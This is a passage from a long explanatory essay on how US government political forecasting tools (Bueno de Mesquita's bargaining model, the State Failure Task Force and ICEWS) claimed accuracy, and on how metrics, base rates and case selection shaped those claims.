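# How earlier computer systems for political forecasting claimed to be accurate, and how the claims held up

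## The three systems and how a forecast is scored

Political forecasting models are computer programs that use information about governments, factions and societies to predict outcomes such as the terms of a negotiated settlement or the countries where a civil war may start. Official American interest in them goes back at least to the Vietnam War. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) recall in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* that much of the early academic work on forecasting in international relations was policy research for the US government. From the 1980s on, three families of tools found government sponsors and users, and the people behind each cited a high success rate on past events as a reason to trust it. The value of such a rate depends on what the tool was trying to predict and how its successes were counted.

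### What each tool was for

The oldest of the three is the expected-utility model of the American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. It predicts only what settlement a given list of people or groups with a stake in a disputed issue will reach. Country specialists supply three numbers for each actor: its preferred position, its influence, and its salience (how much priority it gives to the issue). The program then simulates the bargaining among them. The CIA paid to use the model, and its analysts worked with it from the 1980s. Outsiders know about this mostly through Stanley Feder, a CIA officer who wrote about the model, which he called Policon, after the agency had declassified a summary of the work.

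The State Failure Task Force, later renamed the Political Instability Task Force, dates from 1994. *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes it as a group of distinguished academics, set up at the request of Vice President Al Gore and working as consultants to the CIA. Marshall, a member, wrote in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* (2008) that it aimed to anticipate serious instability two years in advance. For each country-year, meaning one country observed in one year, the task force tried to predict an onset, the start of an episode of instability in a country that had been stable. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, genocides, and "adverse regime changes" as instability. These regime changes include a fall of six or more points within three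 years on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. A bloodless coup against an elected government can therefore count, but a peaceful move to democracy does not. The forecasts were meant for policymakers across several agencies, and Parus Analytics, the consultancy of the political scientist Philip Schrodt, dates their active use to about 2005.

The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS, was a military project for which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was asking industry for ideas by February 2007. *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars* (Keller 2007) reported that the agency wanted help deciding where to send resources before a crisis and intended the system for military commanders. According to Ward (2012), the forecasts went to the staffs of the Combatant Commands, the headquarters that run US forces in each region of the world. The Office of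 Naval Research later took over the funding, according to *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post by Predictive Heuristics, one of the modelling teams. ICEWS worked on a shorter timescale than the Task Force. The version that Ward and colleagues built used monthly data and forecast six months ahead. The system drew on news stories. Lockheed Martin, the contractor, describes a store of over 45 million stories going back to January 1991, from which software extracted more than 25 million events, each tied to a place.

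### Why a buyer asks for the record

An official who receives the output of such a tool can rarely check how it was produced. The bargaining is simulated inside a program, and a statistical weight on infant mortality is nothing like how a desk officer thinks about a country. Goldstone (2008), in *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability*, found intelligence professionals' reluctance to use the models understandable. The models appeared to leave out what the key people wanted and would do next, which mattered most to analysts, along with most of the country's history and culture. Analysts also expected their own judgement to do as well or better.

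A success rate might settle a disagreement like that, whereas arguing about method does not. Anyone can understand a success rate without following the statistics. It also gave the modellers an advantage. An analyst who compares Iran in 2008 with Russia in 1916 makes one forecast about one country. As Goldstone points out, such analysts seldom make predictions for dozens or hundreds of countries, so nobody can work out how often they are right.

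A single forecast proves very little about the forecaster's judgement. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), an article on overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. The standard remedy is to take all the battles that generals gave a 70 per cent chance of winning and check whether they won about 70 per cent of them. This is hard to do in national security because the important events are rare, practitioners seldom put numbers on their expectations, and the most important judgements are often classified.

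A backtest is a test on events whose outcomes are already known, so there is no need to wait for results. Half a century of history supplies thousands of cases at once. Backtests therefore make up most of the record of all three tools, which is why what went into the tests matters so much.

### Scoring a warning

The Task Force and ICEWS models give each country a risk score for each period. Someone has to choose a cut-off, and every score above it counts as a warning. Each case is then a correct warning, a false alarm, a missed onset or a correct non-warning.

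A hypothetical system classifies 1,000 country-years, of which 20 saw an onset. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is 2 per cent. This is realistic, since Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 episodes of instability in roughly 7,500 country-years between 1955 and 2003, or 1.9 per cent. The system correctly classifies 80 per cent of the onsets and 80 per cent of the country-years without one.

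| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 196 | 212 |
| No warning | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classified correctly, which here is 16 events plus 784 non-events out of 1,000, or 80 per cent. Recall is the share of actual events that it warned of, 16 out of 20, which is also 80 per cent. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by an event, 16 out of 212, or about 7.5 per cent, so more than nine in ten warnings were false alarms.

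By comparison, a rule that never warns is right in all 980 quiet cases and wrong in the other 20, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. On accuracy alone, this rule scores higher than a system that catches four-fifths of the wars, even though the rule would miss all of them.

The invented system is still useful. In countries with a warning, an onset follows 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent in countries without one, a fifteenfold difference. That would be enough to decide which embassies should report more often, but it would be a poor basis for moving troops.

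People in this field use the word "accuracy" for different quantities. Goldstone defines it as the average of two success rates, one for the crises and one for the stable countries, so a model that puts 65 per cent of the crises and 75 per cent of the stable countries in the right category is 70 per cent accurate. This definition improves on the ordinary measure because the never-warn rule drops to 50 per cent, but the invented system still gets 80 per cent and its 196 false alarms still do not show. Parus Analytics puts "AUC" in brackets after the word. AUC (the area under a curve that plots correct warnings against false alarms) is the probability that a randomly chosen onset has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet case, and it involves no cut-off. The makers of the Task Force's model and of ICEWS both claimed figures of around 80 per cent, which are hard to interpret without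 knowing which quantity is meant.

Accuracy and precision also depend on which cases are chosen. If the invented test included another 1,000 country-years from places like Norway, where the system correctly gives no warning, the system's accuracy would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, though it would not have caught one more onset. If the test instead kept the 20 onsets but included only 60 quiet cases picked for comparison, the system would give 16 correct warnings and 12 false ones, and its precision would rise to 57 per cent. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* argues that for wars between states, a base rate taken over all possible pairs (Indonesia and Bolivia among them) is almost useless, because hardly any two countries ever fight and so nearly any warning looks alarmist. It is more useful to count only the pairs where someone might have wondered whether there would be a war.

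*Making useful conflict predictions* (Kennedy, 2015) names two difficulties that rare onsets create, fitting the model and choosing the cut-off. A test by Ward and colleagues, from outside the three systems, illustrates the second. They took a much-cited academic model of civil war, which James Fearon and David Laitin had published in 2003 to explain wars rather than forecast them, and projected its risk estimates for 1999 over the next ten years. This gave 1,310 country-years to score, with 40 new conflicts among them. The counts below are theirs, and the percentages are calculated from those counts.

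| Cut-off (probability of onset) | Onsets caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 40 | 0 | 100% | 97% |
| 30% | 2 of 40 | 29 | 6% | 95% |
| 10% | 15 of 40 | 245 | 6% | 79% |
| 5% | 24 of 40 | 495 | 5% | 61% |

As the cut-off is lowered, the model predicts more of the wars, but its accuracy falls. In the top row of the table, where the cut-off is highest, its accuracy looks excellent even though it misses 38 of the 40 wars.

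No statistical rule can determine which row is best, since that depends on how bad a missed war is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *C* times as bad, it is better to warn whenever the probability of an onset is above 1/(1 + *C*). Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad should therefore want a warning whenever the probability is above 10 per cent. King and Zeng suggested surveying policymakers to find out their *C*, and added that people living in the countries at risk might well set it higher.

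One can also skip the cut-off and score the probabilities themselves, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), averaged over all cases, so a perfect score is zero. Forecasts look better on this measure too when events are rare. A forecaster who gives every country in the invented example a 2 per cent chance every year gets a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks close to perfect even though the forecasts give no information about where trouble will start.

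So a system's score should be compared with that of a simple method on the same cases. For accuracy, the obvious comparison is a method that never warns, and for the Brier score it is one that always forecasts the base rate. A more demanding comparison is a method that issues as many warnings as the system does. If the 212 warnings had been assigned at random, about four would have landed on onsets, so the system's 16 clearly shows some skill. But suppose a rule that flags the 212 country-years with the highest infant mortality caught 12 onsets. The rest of the system would then account for four more, and a buyer should be paying for those four.

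### Where the test cases come from

Everything so far applies to any set of cases, including the ones the modellers used to build the model. A score on those cases is called in-sample fit, and it runs high because the model was adjusted to match them. It is especially misleading when events are rare and there are many variables to choose from. King and Zeng found 1,231 variables in the Task Force's data set (many were recodings of others), while Goldstone and colleagues, working with a later version, had 117 usable onsets. If none of the 1,231 variables were related to instability, about 60 would still pass the conventional 5 per cent significance test by chance.

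In an out-of-sample test, the modeller sets some years or countries aside, fits the model to the rest, and scores it on the cases set aside. This is much better than scoring a model on the cases used to fit it, but the reserved cases can still influence the model in a way that is easy to overlook. A researcher who tries thirty models and keeps the one that does best on the reserved cases has, in effect, fitted the model to them too. Ward and colleagues call this "second-order overfitting", and they put most trust in tests on data that the researcher did not have while modelling.

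A live forecast, recorded before the outcome is known, meets that condition because nobody can tune a model to an event that has not happened. However, with two or three onsets a year worldwide, it takes a long time to collect enough cases. The method also works only if someone keeps all the forecasts, including those that turned out to be wrong.

### Scoring a position on a scale

Bueno de Mesquita's model needs a different kind of score, because it predicts a point on a line. Suppose ministers are arguing over a tariff, with 0 standing for no cut and 100 for abolition. If the model forecasts 63 and they settle at 60, the absolute error is 3 points. The method's score is the average absolute error over many issues, and lower is better. Reporting a percentage of correct forecasts, such as the 90 per cent associated with this model, requires deciding how close a forecast must be to count as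 correct. If the allowed margin is wide enough, almost any method will look good.

An error of 3 points on a scale of 100 sounds excellent. Here too the number means little by itself. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, a person who always said 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and if most disputes end somewhere in the middle, by a good deal less. The more revealing rival is the weighted mean, the average of the actors' starting positions, weighted by influence times salience:

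$$\text{forecast} = \frac{\sum_i (\text{influence}_i \times \text{salience}_i \times \text{position}_i)}{\sum_i (\text{influence}_i \times \text{salience}_i)}$$

Suppose the tariff dispute has three actors, at positions 20, 60 and 90, with influence of 50, 80 and 40 and salience of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying influence by salience gives weights of 20, 40 and 20, and the weighted mean of the positions is 57.5. The ministers settled at 60, so this calculation, which can be done by hand, missed by 2.5 points and did slightly better than the simulated bargaining.

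The weighted mean uses the same expert numbers as the bargaining model and leaves out only the bargaining. One issue is too few to compare them, but if they do equally well over a large set of issues, the accuracy comes from the specialists' numbers and the simulation has added nothing to the forecast.

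## The bargaining model and the CIA's 90 per cent figure, 1979–2002

Of the three tools, Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model has the highest claimed success rate. Its supporters say that about 90 per cent of its forecasts for the CIA were right. The figure comes from Stanley Feder. According to Bueno de Mesquita (2010) in *Judging Judgment*, Feder spent twenty years as a political analyst and National Intelligence Officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. Feder wrote about the model in the CIA's internal journal in 1987, in an article that became public in 1995, and again in an academic article in 2002.

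Bueno de Mesquita was a CIA contractor and a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a research institute in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Privatize the CIA?* (1995), he had been doing the agency's work for 15 years. The newspaper mentioned forecasts about the Philippines before and after the Marcos regime, an assessment of the Mexican government's stability, and peace agreements in Cambodia.

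A footnote in Bueno de Mesquita's *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* (2011) quotes a private letter of June 1984 from Charles Buffalano, then deputy director of research at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Buffalano ranked the expected-utility work among the most successful projects in the agency's programme on political methods, and said it had been rigorously evaluated both on past events and in real time. The footnote gives no numbers from that evaluation, which leaves Feder as the only source of accuracy figures.

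### How the model turns estimates into a forecast

In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita defines two of the specialists' three estimates, position and influence, more narrowly than the words suggest. An actor's position is what it currently asks for, or seems to ask for, rather than what it would ideally like. Its influence is its potential to persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could.

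The program then takes the actors two at a time. Actor A looks at actor B, who wants something different, and decides whether to challenge B's position. If A does so, B either resists or gives in, and the model uses B's salience, *S<sub>B</sub>*, as the probability that B resists. If B resists, A wins the contest with probability *P<sub>A</sub>*, which depends on the two sides' relative power and on the support each can expect from third parties. The value of a challenge to A is therefore:

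$$EU_A(\text{challenge}) = S_B\,[P_A U_{\text{wins}} + (1-P_A)\,U_{\text{loses}}] + (1-S_B)\,U_{\text{wins}}$$

Each *U* is the utility of an outcome, meaning how much A values it. If A leaves B alone, things may stay as they are, which the model gives a probability *Q* of one half unless the user has something better. Otherwise B moves of its own accord, to A's benefit with probability *T* or to its cost:

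$$EU_A(\text{no challenge}) = Q\,U_{\text{status quo}} + (1-Q)\,[T\,U_{\text{improves}} + (1-T)\,U_{\text{worse}}]$$

To set *T*, the model assumes that an actor under no pressure moves towards the weighted median, the point on the scale with half the total weight (influence times salience) on either side. If A and B are on opposite sides of the median, B moves closer to A and *T* is 1. If B is between A and the median, B moves away from A and *T* is 0. If A is between B and the median, B may stop short of A or go past it, so *T* depends on how far B moves.

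A challenges when the first quantity is larger than the second. The model calculates this from both actors' points of view, as well as what each believes about the other's calculation. That gives four results per pair, or 180 per round with ten actors.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A government is arguing over how far to cut a fuel subsidy, on a scale from 0 (no cut) to 100 (abolition).

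| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | 10 | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Governing party | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Finance ministry | 80 | 80 | 0.75 | 60 |

The weights add up to 130, and a running total from the bottom of the scale reaches half of that, 65, within the party's share. The median is therefore the party's position, 50. The weighted mean of the three positions is close to that, at 51.5.

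Suppose the ministry considers challenging the party. For simplicity, gains and losses are measured in points on the scale, so winning is worth 30 (the party moves up to 80), losing is worth −30 (the ministry moves down to 50) and the status quo is worth 0. The example calculates *P<sub>A</sub>* with a rule from Bueno de Mesquita's newer model, in which every actor backs the side it prefers with a force equal to its weight times the strength of its preference. The ministry's own force is 60 × 30 = 1,800. The party opposes it with a force of 900, and the unions, who are 30 points closer to the party than to the ministry, add 1,200 to the party's side. The ministry's chance of winning is therefore 1,800 out of 3,900, or 46 per cent.

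$$0.5 \times [0.46 \times 30 - 0.54 \times 30] + 0.5 \times 30 \approx 14$$

The ministry gains nothing by leaving the party alone, since the party is already at the median and has no reason to move. The ministry would probably lose an open fight, but it challenges the party anyway because there is an even chance that the party will not fight. By the same calculation, the unions expect to gain about 12 points from a challenge of their own. If the party accepts whichever demand is closer to its position, it moves to 80. Well over half the weight is then at 80, so the median, which is the model's forecast, moves from 50 to 80.

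This is what the simulated bargaining can add. The average of the same inputs is still 51.5, and a minister planning a budget would want to know which of the two numbers to trust.

But the result depends on a single estimate. If the specialist had put the party's salience at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the ministry and the unions would expect losses of about 3 and 13 points instead of gains, so neither would try to move the party from 50. Salience has this much effect because the model uses it to calculate both the party's weight and the probability that the party resists.

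A full run applies the same reasoning to every pair of actors, moves those who give in, and repeats the process from the new positions until no actor expects to gain by continuing. In *A New Model*, Bueno de Mesquita rules out using the method for outcomes that market forces alone determine, and he expects weaker results where the same people meet so often that they trade favours across issues.

The two formulas also don't fully specify the model. The example relies on assumptions about how actors measure gains and which of two demands the party accepts. Bueno de Mesquita refers readers to earlier publications for such details, but Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, went through those publications and concluded that "no clear elicitation of the model exists in the open literature". Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's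 defence research organisation, had to piece the model together themselves. Bueno de Mesquita did put versions of his newer model online, but an outsider who wanted to check a forecast from the older one, which the CIA used, would have had to reconstruct the model first.

### Two standards of success

Feder judged forecasts by two standards, which he described in terms of a target. According to Bueno de Mesquita's account of the results, the model was on target, meaning in the neighbourhood of the right outcome, about 90 per cent of the time. So were the analysts who had supplied its inputs, when they made their own forecasts. By the stricter standard, the model "hit the bull's eye" in about 60 per cent of cases, and the analysts half as often. For every 100 issues, that works out roughly as follows:

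| | Bull's eye | On target, but no bull's eye | Off target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Analysts | 30 | 60 | 10 |

The model and the analysts both scored the famous 90 per cent. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed this out in 2002. He argued that a model should have to beat the experts, and concluded that this one had not.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita objects that Green reported Feder's findings selectively, leaving out the bull's eyes, where the model did twice as well. He adds that Feder also found that when the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved right.

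He has a point about the omission. A forecast that the subsidy will fall by 30 per cent is more useful than a forecast that it will fall somewhat, and if the model really was exact twice as often, it was useful to the CIA. But Green's objection to the 90 per cent figure still holds. The CIA's own analysts reached that rate without the model, so the figure is not a reason to use it.

The finding about disagreements is harder to reconcile with the rest. If the model and the analysts sometimes predicted opposite outcomes, and the model was right each time, it should have been on target more often than they were. But both were on target about 90 per cent of the time. Either such clashes were so rare that rounding hides them, or most of the disagreements were about detail, in which case this finding repeats the bull's-eye result. The finding would also mean that the model and the analysts mostly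 went wrong on the same issues, which would not be surprising, since the analysts supplied all of the model's information.

The case for the model would therefore have to rest on its bull's eyes, and nobody outside the CIA knows how close a forecast had to be to count as one. Bueno de Mesquita concedes a similar uncertainty about the whole record. He writes that what 90 per cent accuracy means "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the published assessments do not explain how they measured it.

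The form of the forecasts may explain some of the gap. Analysts write sentences, which can be vaguer than the number a program always produces. If an analyst expects "a limited cut" and the government cuts the subsidy by 30 per cent, a fair judge will call the forecast on target, but it cannot be a bull's eye because it gave no figure. Some of the model's advantage could therefore come from intelligence analysts' vague wording, and requiring them to write down a number might have removed that part.

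Pooling may explain some of the rest. If several specialists contributed estimates to one run, the model combined their knowledge, and combined judgements usually beat individual ones. The weighted mean also pools estimates, so it would have been a much better benchmark than the analysts' prose. The results that Bueno de Mesquita relays do not include it. When other researchers eventually made that comparison on European Union decisions, the weighted mean did at least as well as the bargaining model.

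### The cases and the judge

Bueno de Mesquita puts the number of cases at more than 1,700 in *A New Model*, but in his chapter on intelligence analysis from the same year he writes that Feder tested the model more than 1,200 times while at the CIA. The two figures are compatible, since 1,700 is more than 1,200 and the larger figure may include cases from outside Feder's time at the agency, but a fixed list of forecasts would have produced one total.

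The comparison with the analysts comes from Feder's earlier article, which became public in 1995. Bueno de Mesquita does not say how many of the 1,200 or 1,700 cases the comparison covered, so the model may not have hit the bull's eye in 60 per cent of all 1,700, and analysts may not have made rival forecasts for every case.

What kind of questions were these? Feder published a sample, and the political scientists James Ray and Bruce Russett added to it in 1996. Bueno de Mesquita merges the two lists into one of 18 questions. Some of them ask for a degree:

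- How fully will France take part in the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme?
- How much is Mozambique likely to accommodate the West?
- How much support will South Yemen give to the insurgents in North Yemen?

Others call for a name, a date or a price, such as who will win Nicaragua's 1990 election, when Brazil will hold its presidential election, and what crude oil will cost. Several need only a yes or no, including whether the two Koreas will join the United Nations and whether the coup in the Soviet Union will succeed.

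These are serious questions, and most look hard, but combining them in one percentage makes the figure difficult to interpret. Someone who tosses a coin over the Soviet coup has an even chance of being exactly right, while someone who guesses an oil price has almost none. On a yes-or-no question, there is no difference between hitting the bull's eye and hitting the target. A rate of 90 per cent, or of 60, would therefore mean something different for each type of question, and the combined rate would depend on the share of yes-or-no questions in the set. Bueno de Mesquita calls the list a sample but doesn't say how Feder, or Ray and Russett, picked the 18 from among hundreds.

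The dates are also missing. Bueno de Mesquita explains in a note that the CIA has declassified the fact that analysts asked these questions, but not when they asked them. The dates matter because an outcome usually becomes easier to forecast as it gets closer. The Soviet coup of August 1991 lasted three days, and its failure was much harder to forecast on the first morning, with tanks in Moscow, than on the third day, when anyone watching television could see it failing. An election is likewise harder to forecast a year before the vote than a week before.

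Nobody has been able to fill in the gaps from the CIA's files. Fenwick McKelvey filed a Freedom of Information Act request, titled *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, for source code, training manuals and studies of Policon and a related tool, Factions, covering 1978 to 1990. The agency's reply was due in November 2021, and the estimated completion date was October 2023. The website that hosts the request lists it as awaiting a response.

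The remaining evidence is Feder's word, and its value depends on how independent he was. Bueno de Mesquita counts him among the model's "independent auditors". Feder was independent in that he had not invented the model and worked for the customer rather than the seller. He could also see the classified forecasts, which no academic could. But an auditor examines other people's work, and Feder had helped produce the forecasts himself. In a passage that Bueno de Mesquita quotes, Feder recalls that "we foresaw the collapse of a number of governments" with this kind of analysis. He also wanted colleagues to use such models more, and he blamed their reluctance on a culture that defined analysts as people who write reports and regarded those who work with models as mere "methodologists".

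None of this suggests that he made anything up. He also reported that the analysts scored 90 per cent, which he would probably have left out if he had only wanted to advertise the method. But someone who believes in a method, and has to decide whether a forecast of "partial accommodation" came true, will tend to give it the benefit of the doubt. The usual safeguard is to fix the scoring rule in advance and give the forecasts to judges who do not know which method produced them. Bueno de Mesquita mentions no such procedure in his accounts of Feder's work.

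To identify governments that might collapse, Feder compared the policy that the model predicted with the position of the head of government. If the two were far apart, he regarded the leader as vulnerable. He reports that this worked several times in twenty years, but he doesn't say how many leaders looked vulnerable by this test and stayed in office, or how many fell without any warning. As the previous section's table of warnings helps show, both numbers are also needed to judge how good the warning was.

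### How the figure travelled

As late as 1995, a long Los Angeles Times article about Bueno de Mesquita's work for the CIA gave no accuracy figure. It covered a dispute over whether the agency should hire outsiders at all. One sceptic, a fellow of the same institution as Bueno de Mesquita, compared social scientists' predictions of war to the Roman practice of reading chicken entrails, and said the chickens were probably cheaper. The sceptic had reviewed studies by other contractors.

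By 2009 the 90 per cent figure had become the main thing many people knew about the model. Newspapers, books and a television documentary, *The New Nostradamus*, had repeated it. Bueno de Mesquita published a popular book that year, *The Predictioneer's Game*, and a reviewer referred to the "90 percent hit rate" from a CIA report as something readers would expect to hear about.

Retellings of Feder's finding tended to leave out that the analysts were also right 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita states this plainly in his reply to Green. His chapter on game theory and intelligence, in a National Research Council volume on intelligence analysis, reports that the model was accurate 90 per cent of the time, and later that it hit the bull's eye twice as often as the analysts. Neither passage mentions the analysts' own 90 per cent score. An intelligence manager who read only that chapter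 could easily conclude that the analysts had been right 45 per cent of the time.

### Two outside reviews

Ray and Russett's 1996 article in the *British Journal of Political Science* is the most favourable assessment by people who took no part in the CIA's work. They valued forecasts because an author cannot adjust them afterwards to fit what happened, and they treated Bueno de Mesquita's model as one of the better reasons to think that political science could forecast. According to Bueno de Mesquita, they looked at the academic publications that used the model and found it about as reliable as Feder had reported from inside the agency.

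Published forecasts are much better evidence than classified ones, because anyone can compare the text with the event. Bueno de Mesquita writes that hundreds were published, or at least accepted by a journal, before the outcome was known. But published forecasts are a selected sample, because researchers decide which forecasts to write up and editors decide which to print. In a note to *Judging Judgment*, he lists 13 publications as examples of the peer-reviewed forecasts that Ray and Russett had identified, and he is an author of nine. One of the nine, on Nicaragua, was a paper for a conference sponsored by a consulting company, and such papers are not usually considered peer-reviewed.

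The psychologist Philip Tetlock had little reason to defend the CIA's analysts, since his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* had shown that political experts forecast badly. In 2009 he reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's *The Predictioneer's Game* and two other books for *The National Interest*. Bueno de Mesquita quotes the review at length to answer it. Tetlock called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive and praised him as one of the few social scientists who kept track of how accurate their forecasts were, but he also called the numbers "devoid of significance".

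Tetlock's reason was that a hit rate means nothing without knowing how hard the questions were and how many false alarms came with the hits. A weather forecaster in Phoenix can be right 90 per cent of the time by never predicting rain, and someone who always predicts war will predict every war that happens. Tetlock wanted open competition between methods, with results published in journals where others could check them. He also doubted that beating individual experts was much of an achievement, since averaging their opinions usually does it too.

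Bueno de Mesquita and Tetlock agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests, including the need for open contests between methods. Bueno de Mesquita answered the charge that the questions were easy with the list of 18, and he has the stronger case here. Questions about Pakistan's stand on the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, or Beijing's policy on Taiwan's role in the Asian Development Bank, do not look as easy as predicting whether it will rain in Phoenix. But a question can sound difficult and still have an obvious default answer, because governments mostly go on doing what they did the year before. Without the answers and the dates, we cannot tell how often "no change" would have been right.

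He also offered a new test, meant to show that his method did not get its hits by raising false alarms. He gave his newer model 1980 data on about 100 countries, including each one's score on a scale from autocracy to democracy, and ran it forward to 2008, with each round of bargaining representing one year. He compared the results with a forecast that every country would keep its 1980 score. The table gives each method's mean error as a percentage of the scale.

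| Period | Newer model | No change since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

For the first ten years, the model's errors were twice as large as those of a simple rule that predicted no change. Bueno de Mesquita says the model "got a bit ahead of changes in the world", which then caught up around 1990. Another possible explanation is that the model predicted countries would become more democratic, and after the Cold War many did. Its inputs favoured that prediction, because he measured influence by the size of a country's economy. This gave the United States, at the democratic end of the scale, more than twice the influence of any other country. He acknowledges that the model left out domestic politics entirely, for lack of data. A plain guess that the world would grow steadily more democratic might also have beaten "no change" after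 1990, but the model was not compared with that guess.

He also reports a simpler test of whether the model could predict which countries' regimes would change by 2008. It was wrong in 8 of 98 cases, while predicting a change everywhere would have been wrong in 26. That is a real improvement, and there were few false alarms. But it is a backtest using data that stopped in 1980, and the modeller was working some thirty years later, with a new model and a 2009 theory of regime change to set one of its inputs. The test also involved neither the model the CIA used nor the kind of question the CIA asked, so it cannot confirm the 90 per cent figure.

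Bueno de Mesquita rightly called Tetlock's remark about averaging "the telling challenge", and he answered it with the newer model's results on European Union decisions. No such answer exists for the CIA's forecasts, because the specialists' original numbers have never been made public, and without them nobody can calculate what the average would have predicted.

### Khomeini's successor and other single forecasts

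People who vouch for the model often cite one striking case, most often Iran, instead of an accuracy rate. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita published an analysis of who would hold power there after Ayatollah Khomeini. Khomeini died in 1989, and Ali Khamenei succeeded him as supreme leader.

The forecast was published five years before the succession, which counts strongly in its favour, but how much credit it deserves depends on its wording. Naming one man as the next supreme leader is a bold prediction. Naming a few clerics who will dominate the country between them is safer, and naming only the winning faction is safer still. After the event, all of these get summarised as "he predicted Khomeini's successor". Bueno de Mesquita's own list of CIA questions gives only the question, "Who will succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran?", without the model's answer or the date of that answer.

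A later forecast is better documented. In *The Predictioneer's Game*, Bueno de Mesquita predicted that the Copenhagen climate summit would fail. He submitted the manuscript in late summer 2008, and it was ready for the printer by about the start of summer 2009. The summit took place that December and failed. He writes that most people had not expected this when he wrote the book. He judged the forecast correct himself, in an epilogue to the paperback. He also invited readers to judge it, but there was no agreed definition of failure for them to apply.

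Even a flawless forecast of this sort would be weak evidence of how often a forecaster is right. Someone who has made more than a thousand predictions will have a few spectacular successes whether he is right 60 or 90 per cent of the time.

### Changing the outcome

The model was also offered as a way to influence outcomes. In *A New Model* Bueno de Mesquita calls accurate prediction a step towards "political engineering", which he describes as the ultimate use of such tools. A client who knows how the bargaining is likely to go can look for ways to change it. In the subsidy example, the unions might persuade the governing party to care more about the issue, and by the model's calculations, that would be enough to keep the ministry from challenging the party. In the 1984 letter, Buffalano had already praised the model for showing how policies might be changed as well as what they would be.

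Feder valued this side of the work too. The program let analysts ask what would happen if an actor changed its mind or lost influence, and the answers gave them a list of things to watch. He thought it also kept analysts from assuming that the future would resemble the past. A tool can have these benefits even if its forecasts are no better than an average, and they may be what the CIA got out of the program.

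They are very hard to score, however. Suppose the model predicts a settlement at 80, the client follows its advice, and the parties settle at 50. The client will credit the advice, but a critic may say that the forecast was wrong and the advice did nothing. Deciding between them requires knowing where the parties would have settled if the client had not followed the advice. A consultant could get some way towards an answer by recording forecasts in advance, both with and without the advice, over many cases, including those in which the client ignored the advice. Bueno de Mesquita refers readers to Feder's 2002 article for how the model fared in finding ways to engineer different outcomes, but he quotes no success rate.

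## The State Failure Task Force and its first outside review, 1994–2001

The CIA also paid for the State Failure Task Force, but in this case outsiders could check the calculations. In 2001 two political scientists, Gary King of Harvard and Langche Zeng of George Washington University, recalculated the Task Force's forecasts and found that many of its probabilities were several times too high. They also thought its data were the best anyone had collected on state failure.

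In 1994, after a request from Vice President Gore, the CIA brought together academics to search unclassified historical data for conditions that tended to come before the collapse of a government. They worked with people from industry, non-profit organisations and government departments outside the intelligence agencies. Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor in Virginia, published their reports in 1995 and 1998, followed by the third, Goldstone, Gurr and colleagues' *State Failure Task Force Report* (2000). While the work was going on, *U.S. News and World Report* ran a story on it in March 1996, and the Wilson Center's *Environmental Change & Security Project Report* (1999) printed the findings of the second report.

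### What counted as a failed state

The Task Force used "state failure" to mean much more than the collapse of a central government, as in Somalia in the early 1990s. The term covered all the kinds of instability described earlier, as well as "politicides", mass killings of people for their politics instead of their ethnic group. The list of episodes that Goldstone and colleagues published in 2010, after the Task Force had changed its name, includes Rwanda and Yugoslavia. It also includes France in June 1958, when the Fourth Republic was giving way to de Gaulle, and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, during the conflict in Northern Ireland.

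That list merges events in the same country that overlap or follow each other within five years. Afghanistan therefore has a single episode, which began in April 1978 and was still going on when the list ended in 2003. A model that warned of trouble in Afghanistan before 1978 gets credit for one onset, and nothing that happened there in the next 25 years affects its score.

In a paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, critics rejected the whole category of failed states, arguing that it had no agreed definition and that analysts had invented it first and then built data sets to fill it. King (2005) unintentionally showed how broadly the term could be applied in *State Failure*, a blog post written in the week after Hurricane Katrina. He argued that New Orleans, where a third of the police had not reported for work, met the Task Force's definition.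 The Task Force's charter barred it from making forecasts about the United States.

A forecast of "state failure" covers both a bloodless coup and a genocide, though an embassy would prepare differently for each. The broad category gave the modellers more cases, since they would have had very few for a separate model of each kind of onset.

For each year from 1955 onwards and every country with at least half a million people, the Task Force collected hundreds of demographic, economic, political and environmental indicators, along with an expert's assessment of whether the country was stable. It tested a wide range of variables. A later list of those that had failed to improve its forecasts includes drought damage, exports of ores and metals, the number of years a leader had been in office, and the share of a country's land covered by mountains.

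### Comparing failures with a few quiet cases

Nearly all country-years pass without a state failure, so collecting hundreds of indicators for every one takes a lot of work and adds little information. The Task Force therefore borrowed the case-control method from medical research. Researchers studying heart attacks, for example, often compare everyone who has had one with a few similar people who haven't, rather than following a whole population.

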